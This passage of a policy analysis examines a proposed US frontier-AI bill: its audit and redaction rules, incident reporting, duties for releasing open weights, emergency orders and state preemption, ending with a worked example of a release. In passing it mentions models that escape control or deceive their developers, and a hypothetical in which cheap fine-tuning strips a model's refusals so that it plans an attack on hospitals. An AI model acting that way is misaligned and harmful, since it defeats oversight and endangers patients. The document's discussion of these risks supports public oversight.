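|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and release report | Full version | Full version | Redacted version |
| Compliance audit of a large developer | Writes it with access to unredacted records | Redacted copy, and probably the full one | Summary and redacted copy |
| Assessment of a very large developer | Writes it with access to unredacted records | Full version | Summary and redacted copy |
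| Incident reports | Access if reasonably necessary for the work | Full version | No access; combined figures go to Congress each year |

The word "probably" appears in the table because the drafting is muddled. One clause gives the Under Secretary a redacted copy of the compliance audit, but another requires a developer that redacts anything it publishes to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version. The sponsors should fix this, because the lack of an explicit right to see the full report is one of the main weaknesses of the Illinois law.

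For the deeper assessments, the bill lets the Under Secretary overrule a company's redactions. The US attorney general or a participating state's attorney general can request a review if either thinks the company has removed too much. The Under Secretary may read the full report and must decide within 30 days. Journalists can't request a review, and the assessment reports are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so the public would depend on officials to notice that a company had hidden something merely embarrassing.

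The bill covers more incidents than California's law. A developer would have to report within 72 hours if it lost control of a model or if the model's weights were stolen, even if nobody was hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have counted. Members of the public could also report incidents confidentially, which is particularly useful for open-weight models because outsiders may notice trouble before the developer does. But the Under Secretary would have to review only the developers' reports, not the public's.

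The bill does less for employees. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), criticizes it for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Auditors would have a right to interview staff, but an engineer who answered honestly would have no new protection from dismissal. Congress could fix this with a short amendment protecting anyone who talks to a licensed assessor.

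### When publishing weights adds a duty

A developer has to publish a new report when it makes a "substantial modification" to a model. The bill defines this as a significant change in deployment that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk, and lists releasing the weights as one of three examples.

So a company that had sold access to a model since March and decided to publish its weights in June could owe a second report. This makes sense because after June the company could no longer block a customer who asked for help with an attack. But release wouldn't automatically trigger the duty, because the Under Secretary would write the criteria, and publishing the weights of a fairly weak model might not meet them.

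Supporters of open release often argue that a model does little harm by telling people what they could learn elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed this idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), arguing that policymakers should look at marginal risk, meaning how much an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models or a search engine.

The bill adopts only part of that argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information publicly available in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer could cite a textbook to show that information is already public, but not a rival's open-weight model. That would stop developers from using each release to excuse the next, but it could also require a company to treat an ability as dangerous when anyone can already download a Moonshot model that has it. A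 separate clause counts a model's help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", so the company's lawyers could argue that a rival's downloadable model makes the help public.

### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The order Anthropic received in June shows why the procedure matters.

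Under the bill, the Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explained in writing why there was no time. The company could then ask for a hearing, see the information behind the order, and require the government to justify it. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could extend it only by making new findings. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, and send every order to Congress within three days.

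Anthropic had none of these guarantees. But the bill would still allow a sudden shutdown, because the Secretary wouldn't have to publish a provisional order, and courts could review one before a final order only on constitutional grounds. The government could also avoid the bill's procedure by giving a different reason, since the bill requires it only for restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's letter reportedly concerned foreign military intelligence.

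### Where the bill stands

The bill would override state rules on the same subjects. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States could not impose new requirements that developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The word "new" could lead to disputes over whether the bill overrides existing laws, although the summary makes clear that the sponsors intend it to.

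The June draft would have overridden more state laws, but only for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it also covered California's law requiring developers to summarise their training data. The July bill seems to leave that law alone because the law isn't about catastrophic risk, but the bill's new restriction on states has no end date. Nat Purser of AVERI, the institute that promotes AI audits, welcomed the narrower override and the "strong auditing provisions" in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces, but also wanted further changes.

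People in every state would benefit from the deeper assessments under a federal standard, but states couldn't strengthen their own rules if the federal ones proved weak. An expiry date, like the one in the June draft, would force Congress to check whether the federal rules were strong enough.

The bill is unlikely to become law this year. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded only the bill's introduction and referral to two House committees. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had pressed for a committee vote that month and for new language on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in. By September 17, eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

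Trahan issued a summary of an updated version on November 19, with the full text to follow, Targeted News Service reported, so details of the July text may change. Sponsors of any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

### What the developers propose

Anthropic's 2025 proposal asked much less of developers. *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, published that July, proposed that the largest developers publish a safety framework and a system card for each model, with sensitive material redacted. The rules would cover companies with annual revenue of around $100 million or annual spending of around $1 billion. Developers would certify their own compliance. Lying about it would be illegal, and a regulator could punish false documents, but no outsider would have a right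 to see the records behind them. The proposal had no separate rule for open weights, so an open developer above the thresholds would have to publish the same documents as a closed one.

By November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking for much more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

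The evaluators would be the main source of evidence about conduct, since they could see models that a company never releases. Their findings would help the public only if the evaluators could publish them, and METR's November report shows how much a company may want to remove. Most of these measures concern training and internal use, so they make as much sense for a company that later publishes its weights as for one that doesn't. Evaluators may even matter more at an open developer, because the company can contain a serious fault only if they find it before release.

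David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. The concern is reasonable. OpenAI published its own federal blueprint in June 2026, and both it and Anthropic earn most of their money from closed models. They can afford compliance staff, and they would gain if new rules made it harder for rivals to give away a comparable model.

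One reply is that Sacks's charge depends on whom the rules would burden. Under the FRONTIER Act, the most expensive duties fall only on companies that have spent at least $10 billion, and start-ups have to do very little. A wait before using a stronger model would also hold back the leading company most, so a leader that only wanted to stay ahead would be unlikely to ask for one. The charge is stronger against the power to block training. Officials might rely on the leading laboratories for advice about which training is risky, and a newcomer would have fewer people in those discussions. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that danger.

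### The case for keeping weights open

In 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter opposing early limits on open weights. They have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips that run downloaded models, Microsoft rents out computers to run them, and Meta built its reputation among programmers by releasing Llama. Their argument should still be judged on its merits, like Amodei's.

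The main reason to avoid early limits is that the benefits of open weights are already visible, while the case for a ban depends partly on predictions. Hospitals can keep patients' records in-house, and researchers can test models without permission. A ban would remove these benefits immediately, and it might do little for safety if foreign developers kept publishing models of similar ability.

In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

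That was a sensible policy, but the models of 2024 were far weaker. Moonshot has since published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on simulated attacks. Waiting for clear evidence of harm is also riskier once weights are published, because nobody can recall the copies.

Requiring an assessment before a model's weights are released would be a middle course between a ban and doing nothing. It would still allow most open releases, and the assessments would provide the evidence that NTIA lacked. Critics of early limits could accept this requirement without abandoning their main argument, provided that officials couldn't prolong the assessment until the model was obsolete.

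James Landay of Stanford argued in August 2026 that companies don't go far enough when they release only a model's weights, which he called "open distribution". He proposed that universities build fully open models, releasing the data and code that companies usually withhold. The OLMo and Apertus projects have shown that nonprofit groups can build such models at moderate sizes. To compete with the leading models, universities would need funding from a government or a very large donor.

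Even a smaller open model would be valuable for auditing. Researchers could plant a fault in it, give auditors the complete training data, and measure how much the data helped. Students could learn to inspect a model without signing a company's confidentiality agreement, which might ease the shortage of auditors. But a fully open university model wouldn't show what Anthropic or Moonshot had done with theirs. A government could sensibly adopt both Landay's proposal, which would give the public better models to study, and the FRONTIER Act, which would make companies answer questions about the models most people use.

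### One release under each proposal

Suppose an American company in the top tier has sold access to a model since March and decides in June to publish the weights. The company's tests suggest that the model, without its refusal training, could find and exploit flaws in the software that runs hospitals.

Before the company releases the weights, the FRONTIER Act would require it to follow its framework, which must explain how it decides whether to deploy a model. Because publishing the weights would be a substantial modification in this case, the company would also have to publish a new report that includes the results of its risk assessments. It wouldn't need permission to release the weights, and it could publish the report at the same time.

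The licensed assessor could demand the hospital tests and object to the release. If it concluded that the risk was imminent, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could block the release. But the bill doesn't require the company to notify its assessor before a release, so the company could publish the weights the day after deciding to. Requiring very large developers to give, say, 30 days' notice before releasing weights would fix this with little burden, since a company normally plans such a launch for months.

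Under Anthropic's 2025 proposal, the company would publish its framework and a system card and vouch for its own compliance. Under Amodei's plan, outsiders would test the model, and evaluators inside the company might have seen the hospital results in the spring. Landay would want the training data and code published as well. These would help researchers trace the source of the model's hacking skill, but they could also help someone reproduce it.

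After release, the assessor would keep reporting at least every six months, and the annual auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework when it approved the launch. The company would still have to report serious incidents, but only those it learned about. Outsiders could test the weights, but they would depend on the auditor to find out whether a manager had overruled the safety team.

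Suppose that in September a researcher shows that $200 of fine-tuning removes the model's refusals, and that the model then plans a working attack on a hospital. The company might not have to report this as an incident, because nobody has used the method yet and the bill's definition covers only actual harm, loss of control, stolen weights and a model that deceives its developer. But if the assessor decided that the discovery invalidated its earlier approval, it would have to tell the company and the Under Secretary within seven days.

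Under Anthropic's 2025 proposal, the company would at most have to update its documents. Evaluators of the kind Amodei proposes could check whether staff had known about the weakness in June. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could order the company to stop distributing the model, including versions that others had fine-tuned or compressed. The order would bind the company, its affiliates, and anyone who knew about the order and worked with them on the forbidden activity. It probably wouldn't bind a hobbyist running her own copy or a hosting company that had downloaded the files without any arrangement with the developer. The order could slow the model's spread but couldn't undo the release.

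The bill covers developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which might include a company in Beijing that sells access to American customers. If so, the company would formally have to file the same reports and undergo the same assessments as an American developer.

In practice, every duty that depends on the company's cooperation could fail. An American assessor couldn't compel staff in Beijing to answer questions or hand over the hospital tests. The company could ignore the incident rules, and fines of up to $1 million a day would do little to deter a company with no American property to seize. Anthropic's 2025 proposal would have the same problem, and evaluators could work inside a Chinese laboratory only if the company or its government agreed.

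American officials would still have some control within the United States. An emergency order could apply to the developer's American affiliates, and probably to any American host that had a contract with the developer. CAISI could download the weights and publish its own tests, as it did with DeepSeek's models, and businesses could refuse to use a model whose developer had not answered any questions.
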